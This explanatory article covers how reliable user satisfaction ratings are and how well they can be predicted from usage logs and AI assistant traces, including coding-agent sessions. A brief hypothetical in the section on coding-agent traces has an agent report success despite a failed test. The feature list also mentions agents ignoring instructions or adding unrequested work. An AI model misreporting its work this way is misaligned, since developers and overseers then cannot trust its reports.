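Correlations are much higher when researchers compare task averages. MeasuringU, a usability research company, took the average ease rating and the completion rate for each of 286 tasks and found a correlation of 0.66. Across 270 tasks, ease correlated with the logarithm of task time at −0.53. These figures show that people tend to rate hard tasks as hard, but not how well logs can distinguish the ratings of two people who did the same task.

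*Predicting Post-Task User Satisfaction With Weibull Analysis of Task Completion Times* goes further with 68 tasks in business software. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7 straight after each task, and the analysis uses the average for each task. It describes completion times with a Weibull curve, in which the share of people still working after t seconds is

S(t) = exp(−((t − t₀)/τ)^γ)

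Here t₀ is "click time", the minimum needed to operate the interface, and τ is "think time", which grows as people have more trouble working out what to do. The exponent γ describes whether the rate at which people finish rises or falls over time. One task had a click time of 19.6 seconds and a think time of 38.2 seconds, so 37% of people are still working after 57.8 seconds, according to the curve. Click time and think time together explained 66.5% of the variance in average satisfaction, and adding the completion rate didn't help.

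Each average combines the answers of 14 to 18 people, which cancels much of the noise in a one-item rating. More explainable variance may therefore remain than the small amount left, according to the article, by the limited reliability of such a rating. If differences between tasks made up only a quarter of the variance in single ratings, averages over 17 people would have a reliability of 0.85, and nearly a fifth of the variance would still be open to explanation.

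Behaviour and ratings correlate much more strongly across group averages than across individual users. In *Predicting Task Completion with the System Usability Scale*, Sauro reports that individual users' questionnaire scores and task success usually correlate at 0.2 to 0.3 within a test, so one explains 4% to 9% of the variance in the other. He then grouped 833 users from 122 studies by the share of tasks they had completed, and the groups' completion rates correlated with their average SUS scores at 0.9. The average score was 40 among users who completed no tasks and 70 among those who completed all of them, but the groups included many satisfied users who failed and dissatisfied users who succeeded.

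Completion also becomes uninformative when nearly everyone succeeds. In Sauro's data, 26 people did the same tasks in two web applications for reporting business expenses. They completed 89% of the tasks in one and 97% in the other, but their average SUS scores were 53 and 82. Even if the questionnaire's reliability were only 0.70, with an SEM of 8.3 points, measurement error would typically shift the difference between the two averages by about 2.3 points. The 29-point difference is therefore a real difference of opinion, which the completion rates barely reflect. Sauro points out that employees have to finish an expense report to be reimbursed, so they finish it however awkward the software is.

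Logging task times might have revealed more of the difference. Winter and Hinely (2011) conclude in *Examining Correlations in Usability Data to Effectivize Usability Testing* that no single metric can measure usability, but that completion times may point to problems.

### What else goes into a rating

People judge a product partly against what they expected of it. In *Usability and User Experience*, Lewis and Sauro cite research by Michalco and colleagues (2015) in which prior expectations changed people's ratings, and the effect depended on whether the product turned out better or worse than expected. Those expectations form before the log begins. Sauro also found that a single hard task affected SUS scores only among users with less experience of the product. Someone who has used a product for months presumably has many other sessions to judge it by.

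People also differ in how they use a rating scale, and a lasting habit of this kind, like Ana's politeness, is part of the true score. Longo (2018), in *Experienced mental workload, perception of usability, their interaction and impact*, notes that it is hard to compare different raters on an absolute scale. If these habits matter, performance should correlate more strongly with ratings within one person than between people, because a generous rater is generous about every task. Sauro and Lewis's data fit this. Among different users doing the same task, satisfaction correlated with completion at 0.41 and with time at −0.39. Across a single user's tasks, the correlations were 0.56 and −0.54. Some of the increase may instead arise because tasks can differ more in difficulty than users do in skill.

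Appearance affects judgements of ease too. UC Irvine's course notes, *measurable factors*, observe that people often perceive an attractive design as easier to use even when its objective usability is low. Lewis and Sauro list trust and perceived beauty among the outcomes that matter in user experience. A click log contains neither, although other signals may recover some of the effect of appearance. In *Predicting Webpage Aesthetics with Heatmap Entropy*, Gu, Jin and colleagues (2018) showed 30 people 40 web pages for three seconds each and measured how widely their gaze scattered. Across pages, rather than across people, scatter correlated with beauty ratings at −0.65, so gaze tended to wander more on the pages rated less beautiful.

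Memory causes another mismatch, because total task time counts every minute equally, but people filling in a questionnaire may not. Sauro and Lewis cite evidence that the last task particularly influences the final rating, and suggest that an unusually good or bad first task could too. Suppose Ana struggles with the booking site's calendar for three minutes and then finishes smoothly, while another user has the same three minutes of trouble at the end. Their total times and error counts are identical, but the other user may leave with a worse opinion.

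People may also misjudge how well they did. In five studies that Hornbæk and Law examined, users' opinions about speed had an average correlation of 0.30 with measured times. In six studies, users' opinions of their own accuracy had an average correlation of 0.22 with their actual results. Neither average was distinguishable from zero, and the results varied widely between studies. A user can therefore be pleased with a session that seemed quick and accurate but was neither.

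Finally, the same action can mean opposite things. MeasuringU notes that two minutes is fast for filing taxes, while one minute is painfully slow for logging in. On a news site, a long visit may come from an interested reader or from one who can't find the right article. A follow-up question to an AI assistant is just as ambiguous. Suppose time correlates with satisfaction at 0.5 among interested readers and at −0.5 among confused ones. If the two groups are equally large and otherwise alike, the overall correlation is zero, and a predictor that can't distinguish them will give time no weight.

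### From one website to another

A long visit can mean different things on different websites, so a predictor trained on one site can be wrong about another. Engl, Mottok and Burmester tested how well predictors transfer between websites in a study for CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. They recorded the eye movements of 121 users on six websites and trained models to predict usability and user experience, which is broader than usability and includes how appealing people find a product.

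They measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which scores predictions of categories, such as satisfied and dissatisfied. With two categories, let TP and TN be the numbers of users whom the model correctly labels satisfied and dissatisfied, and let FP and FN be the numbers whom it wrongly labels satisfied and dissatisfied. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

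The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation r with the categories coded as 0 and 1. It is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses. If 50 users are satisfied and 50 are not, and the model gets 40 of each group right, the MCC is (1,600 − 100)/2,500, or 0.60. Always choosing the most common category does not raise the MCC. If 90 of 100 users are satisfied, a model that labels everyone satisfied is right 90% of the time, but its MCC is 0 by convention.

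Within a website, the models reached 0.751 and 0.780. When Engl and colleagues trained models across websites, the figures fell to 0.196 for usability and 0.338 for user experience. With two equally common categories and equal numbers of both kinds of mistake, the within-site figures would correspond to 88% and 89% correct, and the cross-site figures to 60% and 67%. Guessing would give 50%.

Such a drop probably occurs because the link between gaze and opinion differs from site to site. A long look may show interest on a recipe page but confusion on a payment form. Speicher and colleagues found a similar problem with cursor movements, where most of their correlations did not recur across sets of news pages. Noise in the ratings is an unlikely explanation for the drop, because changing the training data doesn't make anyone's answers less consistent.

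Gaze data records more than an ordinary log, because it includes what people looked at and hesitated over without clicking. If gaze models transfer poorly, a company has little reason to assume that a click-based predictor trained on one product will work on the next. Some coarse events could still transfer better than fine ones. For example, failing to complete a purchase probably annoys people on most sites.

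### Recovering some of what is missing

Many of these causes leave evidence, even if the usual log omits it. Task context is the easiest to add. Dividing a user's time by the typical time for the same task shows whether two minutes was quick or slow, which solves the problem of taxes and logins. Separating click time from think time, as in the analysis of business software, helps distinguish a slow system from a confusing one. The user's purpose matters too. That analysis cites the psychologist Marc Hassenzahl's distinction between a "goal mode", when people want to get something done, and an "activity mode", when they are exploring and care less about efficiency.

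A user's history can show their rating habits and prior experience. Hill and colleagues' film service made fairly good predictions from past ratings, without any record of how people watched the films. But new users have no history, and a predictor that mostly repeats a person's usual rating will miss sessions that went unusually badly.

Free text can explain why a long session ended in a good rating, which click counts can't do. Ana might write, for example, that the calendar was slow but she got the dates she wanted. However, the people who write comments may not be typical users, and a comment submitted with a rating will reflect the same mood as the rating. The correlations in the two meta-analyses come from numerical measures, so they don't show how much text would improve predictions.

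### Telling noise from missing information

A company with a weak predictor needs to know whether to improve its ratings or its logs. It can find out by asking some users for a second rating. Imagine two companies whose predictors both have an R² of 0.30:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between first and second ratings | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Variance the predictor explains | 30% | 30% |
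| Noise in the rating | 60% | 20% |
| Stable opinion the predictor misses | 10% | 50% |
| R² against the average of both ratings | 0.43 | 0.33 |

The variance splits as it does for Hill and colleagues' film ratings. Averaging the two ratings raises the reliability from 0.40 to 0.57 for Company A and from 0.80 to 0.89 for Company B. R² rises in proportion, by about 43% for Company A and 11% for Company B. Company A should therefore collect more ratings from each person, and Company B should look for new signals. This split assumes that opinions stay the same between the two ratings and that the log doesn't reflect a passing mood.

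A new signal gives a more direct demonstration that information was missing. If adding it improves predictions for people whose ratings the program has not seen, part of what looked like noise was predictable after all. Sauro and Lewis published the correlations among five measures for 325 users, which are enough to work out an example. The best weighted sum of completion, time and errors would have an R² of about 0.13 with the rating at the end of the test. Adding users' average satisfaction after each task would raise it to about 0.42. (Both figures describe the users behind the correlations, but with so few measures and so many people the exaggeration is only about one percentage point.)

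So about 29% of the variance in the final rating was predictable, but not from the performance measures. If the average alpha of 0.85 applies to these users, another 15% is noise, and the remaining 43% is consistent opinion that none of the four measures accounted for.

Satisfaction ratings given after each task are a favourable choice of new signal because they share the person's rating habits and mood in that session with the rating being predicted. Some of the improvement would therefore not carry over to ratings from another day. Collecting them also requires asking users for ratings, which a proxy is supposed to avoid.

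Longo did the reverse, predicting performance from questionnaires. Participants searched for information on YouTube, Wikipedia and Google, and each task had one of five outcomes, from giving up to finding the correct answer. Adding questionnaires about mental workload to the SUS greatly improved the predictions, so people could report information about their performance that the SUS alone did not capture.

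A signal that adds nothing to the prediction is harder to interpret. The remaining variation may be only noise, or the company may have picked the wrong signal or tested it on too few people. A second rating can distinguish these cases, because a large gap between R² and reliability means that some of the remaining variation is not noise. Second ratings also cost much less than an eye tracker, so it makes sense to collect them first.

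## How reliable ratings of AI assistants are

A company that wants to know how well it could predict ratings of its AI assistant needs to know how reliable those ratings are. With the well-established SUS alpha of 0.91, a perfect proxy would have a correlation of 0.95 with SUS scores. That alpha may not apply to ratings of assistants, because most of the evidence for it comes from ordinary software. Few assistants ask users ten questions after a chat, and they typically ask for a star rating or a thumbs up or down instead.

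### The SUS on ChatGPT

In *Investigating the Effect of Sample Size and Respondent Characteristics on Usability Measurement*, Swacha, Radliński and colleagues (2025) surveyed students in Poland, Portugal and Germany about ChatGPT. They used the all-positive SUS and the mTAM, a twelve-item questionnaire about how useful and easy to use a product is. In 231 responses, alpha was 0.868 for the SUS and 0.901 for the mTAM. They also list earlier ChatGPT studies, four of which reported an alpha for the SUS. The last column below is the square root of alpha.

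| Who rated ChatGPT | People | Alpha | Highest correlation for a proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, Indonesia | 121 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Users with clinical questions, Germany | 40 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Healthcare workers, Saudi Arabia | 194 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Users analysing qualitative data, Slovenia | 85 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Students in Poland, Portugal and Germany | 231 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

All five alphas are below 0.91, although the questionnaire and the product's name are the same. With 121 respondents, an alpha is unlikely to fall from 0.91 to 0.61 by chance. The Indonesian students may have agreed more about ChatGPT than users of many different products agree about theirs, or they may have found the statements a poor fit for a chatbot. Either way, a company that assumed 0.91 for these students would set the ceiling at 0.95 instead of 0.78.

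Swacha and colleagues also drew thousands of random samples from their data to see how far a small group's average SUS score differs from the full group's. The typical gap was 5.6 points with five students and 1.3 with 100. These gaps imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 15.6, and therefore a standard error of measurement (SEM) of 5.7 points. The SEM for the Moodle students, whose scores had a reliability of 0.91, was 4.5.

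Students who used ChatGPT more often also gave it higher SUS scores (a rank correlation of 0.41), as did those who knew it better (0.28) or knew more about its competitors (0.21). These differences are part of the true score, so they raise reliability. If frequency of use accounts for 17% of the variance (0.41²), a survey of people who all use ChatGPT equally often would have a reliability of about 0.84 instead of 0.87, even if they answered just as carefully.

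Swacha and colleagues asked the students to complete the survey twice, between a few hours and a week apart, and 171 of the 259 did. This design could have measured retest reliability, but they used the repeat to clean their data and reported no retest coefficient. They removed students whose two sets of answers differed by more than one point per item on average, and analysed only the second set from the others who had answered twice. A coefficient calculated from the remaining students would be too high, because the least consistent ones were removed. Using all 171 pairs would give a fairer estimate.

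Chatbot-specific questionnaires also lack retest data. One example is *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026), which uses ten statements modelled on the SUS to measure how trustworthy people find an assistant's answers. Each of 193 participants used two of five assistants for 15 minutes and rated each one straight afterwards. Alpha was 0.87, but participants were told to set traps, such as questions about people who don't exist. The researchers acknowledge that this made the ratings vary more than they would in everyday use, which favours a high alpha.

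The hallucination scale took 4.2 minutes on average, which is a lot to ask of someone who wanted a recipe.

### One rating per session

Coefficient alpha needs at least two items, so it can't be calculated for a single star rating. Some researchers assume that such ratings are reliable. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of a Chinese AI assistant reliable because users gain almost nothing by clicking. That suggests the clicks are sincere, but a sincere click can still depend on a passing mood. Hong and colleagues found 65 dislikes in 40,000 sampled sessions, so a company that needs repeat ratings to check reliability can't count on finding them in its logs and has to ask users for them.

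| What the company collects | What the agreement shows | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A second question in the same session | Consistency within one sitting | Both questions measure the same opinion equally well, and their errors are unrelated |
| A second rating of the same session, days later | Consistency over time | The user's opinion hasn't changed, and the user doesn't just repeat the old rating |
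| One rating for each of several sessions | How much users differ in general satisfaction | The sessions are similar enough to compare |

The easiest way to estimate a question's reliability is to add a second question. If the two measure the same opinion equally well, the correlation between their answers estimates the reliability of either one alone. The hallucination scale gives a rough guide, because it has a positive and a negative statement on each of five topics. After reversing the negative answers, Müller and colleagues found correlations of 0.65 to 0.79 within the pairs. One such statement would therefore have a reliability of around 0.7 and a ceiling of 0.84. Like alpha, this method can overestimate reliability because it counts a bad mood as part of the opinion. It can also underestimate reliability, because questions such as "Was the answer correct?" and "Would you use the assistant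 again?" ask about different things and may correlate weakly.

One person's ratings of several sessions can't be treated as a retest, because the sessions themselves may differ in quality. For *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), 146 people held 2,124 conversations with AI assistants, an average of about 14.5 each, to plan trips, meals, gifts and courses of study. After each conversation, they rated the advice from 0 to 2 for detail, practicality and variety. Both the tasks and the assistants varied, and the assistants came from several companies. If someone gave one plan a 2 and the next a 1, the second plan may have been worse.

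Suppose that 30% of the variance in star ratings comes from users' general opinions of an assistant, 40% from their opinions of the particular session, and 30% from error. If one session's quality is unrelated to the next, a user's ratings of two sessions correlate at 0.30. Two ratings of the same session, with independent errors, correlate at 0.70. A company that mistook the 0.30 for the reliability would set the ceiling on a proxy's correlation with the ratings at 0.55 instead of 0.84. A good proxy could legitimately exceed 0.55, because the trace records how this session differed from others.

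Repeating the task doesn't solve the problem because, as Swacha and colleagues point out, a chatbot's answers may change from one session to the next, and the user has learned something from the first attempt. Ratings of several sessions are still useful for finding users who are unhappy with the assistant in general. With the same invented shares, a user's average rating over 14 sessions would have a reliability of 0.86 as a measure of general satisfaction.

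Showing users a recording of their own session and asking them to rate it again keeps the task and the answers fixed. But users who remember their first rating may repeat it, which makes the ratings look more reliable than they are. Users who have forgotten how long they waited for each reply will judge only the text, and their ratings may change for that reason. Users may also have acted on the advice in the meantime. Someone who gave a travel plan five stars on Monday may give it two after finding the museum closed on Saturday, which is a real change of opinion. A longer gap between ratings makes users less likely to remember the first one but gives them more time to forget the session or discover that the advice was bad.

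### Judging the same answer twice

A few recent studies have asked people to judge the same AI output more than once. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The model wrote one answer with access to personal information about them and the other without it. Three days later, ten participants judged the same stored pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

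| First judgement | Same answer preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Tossing a coin would give 50%. As Hill and colleagues explained for film ratings, a perfect predictor can beat a repeat rating, so the ceiling may be above 68%. Suppose that a person has a stable preference in every pair and reports it with probability p each time. Two choices agree if both match the preference or neither does:

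p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

The solution is p = 0.80, so a program that correctly predicted every stable preference would match 80% of the choices. The formulas for questionnaires give the same result. If each answer in a pair is equally likely to win, 68% agreement corresponds to a correlation of 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36 between the two rounds of choices. The square root of 0.36 is 0.60, and a correlation of 0.60 corresponds to predicting 80% of the choices correctly.

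The 80% limit assumes that every pair is equally hard to judge. At the opposite extreme, people would always repeat their choice on 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. Agreement would still be 68%, but even a perfect predictor would be right only 68% of the time. The true limit lies between 68% and 80%.

The preference model in the same paper matched 72.8% of the "much better" choices made by people it was not trained on, which is almost the rate at which returning participants repeated their own. The same calculation puts the limit for those choices between 74% and 85%, so the model may have room to improve by only about 1 percentage point or by as much as 12.

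Ten people are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 68% would be about 57% to 77%. The researchers chose pairs in which the personal information made a substantial difference, and people may repeat their choices less often when the answers are more alike. However, a participant who switched to "about the same" counted as inconsistent, though this is a milder change than preferring the other answer.

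The best evidence on the reliability of scores comes from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found 683 pairs in which one person had scored the same or nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of them, or 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They then examined 44 pairs that differed by at least 15 points even though the prompt, reply and model were identical. The average difference in these pairs was 35 points, but this is weak evidence about typical ratings because pairs with smaller differences were excluded. Estimating reliability would require all the identical pairs, including those with matching scores.

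The individual cases raise doubts about whether a true score always exists. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The average is 53, but it is hard to believe that this number reflects a real opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers "non-attitudes", which people give because a form requires an answer. They put 25 of the 44 pairs in this category, and no model could predict those ratings well.

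Other inconsistencies may be partly predictable. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer can seem either balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader has in mind. They call this a "constructed preference" because the person forms it while answering. If an earlier message shows that the user wanted a straight answer, a program that reads the whole trace could predict the lower score. A retest that shows the user only the reply would count that difference as error and set the ceiling too low. To sort the pairs this way, the researchers had to judge whether anyone could plausibly have an opinion about the content, so the proportions are open to dispute.

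None of these studies reports a retest coefficient for an ordinary star rating of a session. The closest comparison is still Hill and colleagues' film service, where ratings made six weeks apart correlated at 0.83. But films don't change between viewings, and most people have had more practice rating films than rating assistants.

### Users and outside annotators

Hiring people to read transcripts is often easier than reaching the original users a second time. Researchers then report how well these annotators agree with one another. The data collected for *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) show why this agreement does not measure the reliability of the users' own ratings.

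In one study of an Alexa assistant that guided people through recipes and household repairs, three annotators rated the transcripts of 100 conversations from the user's point of view. Users had already rated these conversations, and the sample included 20 for each rating from one to five stars. One or two stars counted as negative and three or more as positive.

| | Same verdict | Correlation | Kappa |
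|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with one another | 80% | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Annotators with the user | 61% | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The 61% is only one percentage point higher than calling every conversation positive would have achieved, since 60 of the 100 users had given three stars or more.

Ferreira and colleagues think the annotators were stricter than the users, because the annotators gave an average of 2.7 stars and the users gave 3.4. But the sample had 20 conversations at each of the five user rating levels, so the users' average for these 100 conversations was 3.0. The 3.4 appears to be the average for all rated conversations. The gap on the sample was therefore only 0.3 stars, and strictness alone is unlikely to explain such a low correlation.

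If the annotators' shared view captured users' true opinions perfectly and one annotator's reliability is 0.70, the users' ratings would need a reliability as low as 0.24²/0.70, or 0.08, for noise in them to explain the correlation of 0.24. Ratings that noisy would be close to worthless. It seems more likely that the transcripts lacked much of what the users were rating, such as whether dinner turned out well or how long the device took to answer. Deciding between these explanations would require a second rating from the same users.

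The annotators' agreement of 0.70 measures how consistently outsiders interpret a transcript. They read the same words and may share ideas about good service, so they can agree with one another and all be wrong about the user's satisfaction. Müller and colleagues, who calculated no agreement between raters for their hallucination scale, make the related point that someone who watches another person's session can report their own impression of it but not the participant's.

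Averaging ratings from more annotators makes the average more reliable, but it doesn't make the original user's rating any more consistent. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, had crowd workers rate 200 written conversations in which one person recommended films to another. For satisfaction, one annotator's rating had a reliability of 0.30, while the average of about five had a reliability of 0.69. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of 20 would reach 0.90.

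Annotators can disagree with one another even when each person's ratings are consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how similar two AI responses were. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters and is unrelated to coefficient alpha, was only 0.37. Yet annotators were highly consistent with their own earlier judgements when they saw the same pair again in reverse order after a long delay. Their standards were stable but differed from person to person, and a program with a record of each person's past judgements could learn them.

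How well outsiders match users varies with the task. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), annotators tried to identify the emotions that writers had reported for their own posts, and kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45. Language models did better than human annotators on most emotions. By contrast, *Substance over Style* (2025) found that users of AI coaching agents and human experts agreed more with each other than with a language model when all three answered the same 19 questions about 155 conversations. The model came closer to the users on concrete questions about goals.

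A predictor could match users' ratings more closely than annotators do, because it can learn from examples which conversations users like, while annotators rely on their own standards. It may also have information that a transcript leaves out, such as response times. In customer support, Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, found a correlation of about 0.65 between a language model's reading of the conversation and the customer's own rating. If the model's reading doesn't share the rating's error, this correlation can't exceed the square root of the rating's reliability, so the reliability is at least 0.65 squared, or about 0.42. Here, the customer's mood that day counts as part of their opinion rather than as error.

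### When the ceiling carries over

The formulas used for the SUS also apply to star and thumb ratings, as long as the proxy is unrelated to the error in the rating, but the SUS's reliability of 0.91 does not. The company has to estimate reliability from repeated ratings of the same kind, given by similar users of the same assistant. It should ask users to rate the same session again if it wants to predict how they judge that session, but it needs each user's ratings from several sessions if it wants to predict who is generally dissatisfied.

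Suppose 400 users rate their own session, then rate a recording of it a few days later, and the two sets of star ratings correlate at 0.60. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.53 to 0.66, which puts the ceiling on a proxy's correlation with the first ratings between 0.73 and 0.81. With 100 users, the ceiling would lie between 0.68 and 0.84. A proxy that correlates at 0.70 with the first ratings has an R² of at most 0.49, which is 82% of the maximum if the reliability is 0.60. Using the SUS figure of 0.91 instead would give 54%, and the company might then spend a year looking for signals that don't exist.

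Raw agreement can make thumbs ratings look more reliable than they are when nearly everyone gives the same answer. If 90% of ratings are thumbs up, two unrelated sets of ratings agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Observed agreement of 90% would then mean a kappa of only 0.44. With the same share of thumbs up on both occasions, kappa equals the correlation between them, so the reliability is 0.44 and the ceiling on prediction is 0.67. A new version of the assistant that pleased more people could change both figures, even if each user clicked as carefully as before.

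## Predicting satisfaction from AI assistant traces

Suppose the library's web developer asks a coding agent to fix the calendar on the booking site. A click log would contain two messages and an eleven-minute wait. The trace would also show that the agent edited three files and reported success despite a failed test, and that the developer complained in the second message that Sundays were still missing. If the developer then kept the repaired code, the trace would show that too.

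*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 traces of this kind from open-source developers who agreed to share them. The traces contain more than 229,000 user messages and two million tool calls, actions such as editing a file or running a command. In half of all turns, users corrected the agent, rejected its work, reported a failure or interrupted it. About 59% of the code that agents wrote was kept in users' commits, the saved versions of a project.

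Corrections and discarded code can still mislead. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites research on 11,579 sessions in which developers rarely specified the whole task at the start and refined their requests as they went, so a correction may be an ordinary step in the work. The share of code that users keep is also ambiguous. Baumann and colleagues found that users kept 65% of the agent's code when it wrote nearly all of the code they committed, and 56% when they wrote some themselves. The higher share may reflect better work by the agent or less checking by users. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, similarly found that users' follow-up messages were informative about users but noisy as a signal for improving a model.

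SWE-chat can't show how well traces predict user satisfaction, because a language model scored each session's success. Measuring this would require traces paired with users' own ratings.

Search engines provided the first large collections of behaviour logs paired with satisfaction ratings. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reviews two decades of research that treated a click on the top result, or more than 30 seconds on a page, as a sign of satisfaction and a quick rewording of the query as a sign of dissatisfaction. Researchers used these signals in regressions and decision trees to predict satisfaction, and from 2015 did the same for voice assistants. Ferreira and colleagues tested 39 features on more than 5,000 rated conversations with the Alexa recipe and repair assistant. No feature had a correlation above 0.26 with the ratings, and the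 strongest predictor was how far the user got through the task. Users who completed a task gave 4.17 stars on average, compared with 3.05 from those who never started one.

### Star ratings of a coding agent

Chen and colleagues used a method they call PULSE to predict the star ratings users gave a coding agent, based on their OpenHands data from about 15,000 users. If a user rated several pieces of work in one session, the researchers averaged those ratings. Users rated 1,747 sessions, about 5% of the total, and the mean session rating was 4.07 stars.

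To choose features, the researchers showed language models a sample of traces and asked what distinguished sessions with high and low ratings. Experts then merged and refined the suggestions until 15 features remained:

| Features | Number | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| User's sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) | 1 | A language model's labels |
| Type of task, such as fixing bugs | 1 | A language model's labels |
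| Agent's failings: misunderstood the request, ignored an instruction, did too little analysis, testing or debugging, left work unfinished, added things nobody asked for | 7 | A language model's labels |
| Number of messages from the user | 1 | A count |
| Actions in git, the program developers use to save and share code: commit, push, pull, reset, rebase | 5 | The record of events |

The language model's instructions were to look for the seven failings in the user's messages. If an agent skipped its tests and the user never mentioned it, the model would probably not label the failing. So if a user notices a bug, says nothing about it and gives two stars, these features contain little that would help predict the rating.

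Chen and colleagues fitted three kinds of program and tested them by five-fold cross-validation. They also gave three LLM judges the full traces and instructed them to estimate the user's satisfaction from 1 to 5.

| Predictor | Correlation with rating | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.29 | 1.44 | 1.02 |
| Gradient boosting (trees that correct one another) | 0.27 | 1.44 | 1.03 |
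| Logistic regression | 0.24 | 1.39 | 1.07 |
| LLM judge, Claude 4 | 0.23 | 2.04 | 1.70 |
| LLM judge, o3 | 0.22 | 2.17 | 1.87 |
| LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 | 2.52 | 2.05 |

The random forest's predictions have a correlation of 0.29 with the ratings (95% confidence interval about 0.25 to 0.33). Even after the best rescaling, they would account for only 8% of the variance in ratings (0.29²).

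Without rescaling, the random forest's predictions account for less of the variance in ratings. For any predictor, the mean squared error is at least (1 − r²) times that variance. The logistic regression had a mean squared error of 1.39 and a correlation of 0.24, so if the table gives ordinary correlations, the variance is at most 1.39/(1 − 0.24²), or about 1.47. Guessing the average rating every time would then give a mean squared error of at most about 1.47, barely above the forest's 1.44, so the forest's R² was no more than about 0.03. The forest ordered the sessions better than the logistic regression did, but its predictions were probably too spread out.

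User sentiment and git push, which uploads code to a shared copy of the project, were the most important features. Git push had a correlation of only 0.12 with the rating, and commit had 0.10. Chen and colleagues also read 20 low-rated sessions and found repeated errors, such as failed tests and missing software, that made users increasingly frustrated. These understandable causes are some evidence that the ratings aren't mostly noise, although 20 sessions is a small sample.

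Nearly 1,000 users rated the 1,747 sessions, but only 12.75% of them rated more than one, so this small group must account for roughly 900 sessions, about half the total. Chen and colleagues do not mention keeping each person's sessions together when they split the data. The program may therefore have learned some habits of people it was later tested on, though none of the features identifies a user directly.

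### Who leaves a rating

Chen and colleagues compared rated and unrated sessions on all 15 features. The clearest difference was in the number of messages, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.32. A randomly chosen rated session would have more messages than a randomly chosen unrated one about 66% of the time, counting ties as half.

Some of that difference may come from how the researchers asked for ratings. The stars appeared after every piece of work, so a user who made ten requests had ten chances to rate.

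The other 14 differences were around 0.1 or smaller, and Chen and colleagues conclude that users who don't leave ratings probably run into similar problems. But two groups can behave alike and still feel differently about the agent. If mildly pleased people seldom leave ratings, a program trained on everyone else's could misjudge them, and the unrated sessions would not reveal the mistake. The researchers could check by offering a random sample of users a small payment for a rating.

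Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model noise in the ratings. Noise probably varies between sessions, because some sessions have several ratings and an average of several contains less error than a single rating. Their data could therefore provide a rough test of whether noise is the main obstacle. If it is, the predictor should do better on sessions with several ratings than on sessions of similar length with only one.

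Some of the same researchers later worked on *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which predicts whether an agent's code survives in the final version of a change instead of predicting user ratings. The paper calls ratings subjective and noisy, because people may click by accident, judge by surface impressions or discover a bug later. The best program had an AUC of 0.69, meaning it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Other versions trained to predict survival from real sessions had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.65, so some of the best program's lead could be luck. Programs trained only on benchmark tasks did no better than guessing.

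Code survival is also noisy, since a developer may delete good code after a change of plan. In the OpenHands data, pushing code had a correlation of only 0.12 with star ratings, so a program could predict what happens to the code and still predict satisfaction poorly.

### Language models as judges

The LLM judges in the PULSE comparison gave lower scores than users did, and o3 rarely gave five stars. The judges were also worse at telling better-rated sessions from worse-rated ones. Low scores alone don't explain their low correlations, because lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change a correlation.

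The published error figures for the three judges can't all be correct. A mean absolute error can't exceed the square root of the mean squared error, but Claude 4's mean absolute error is given as 1.70 and its mean squared error as 2.04, which has a square root of 1.43. The other two judges' figures have the same problem. The correlations may still be right, but the size of the judges' errors is uncertain.

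The comparison also put the judges at a disadvantage. In each round of cross-validation, the random forest learned from about 1,400 ratings, while the judges received instructions but no examples. With examples, a judge could learn how generously these users rate and which failures they forgive. The judges were also 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

Human annotators have similar trouble judging users' satisfaction. Their judgments had a correlation of 0.24 with the ratings of people who used Ferreira and colleagues' Alexa assistant, almost the same as Claude 4's 0.23 with OpenHands users. In customer support, however, Hong and Potteiger found a correlation of 0.65 between a language model's judgments and customers' ratings. This may be because customers say more openly whether their problem is solved, or because their ratings are more reliable.

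Conversations between people are also hard to judge. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to score 1,636 conversations between strangers, who had each answered a survey about how their conversation went. With the best instructions for each model, the highest correlation with the survey scores was 0.32 for recordings and 0.28 for transcripts.

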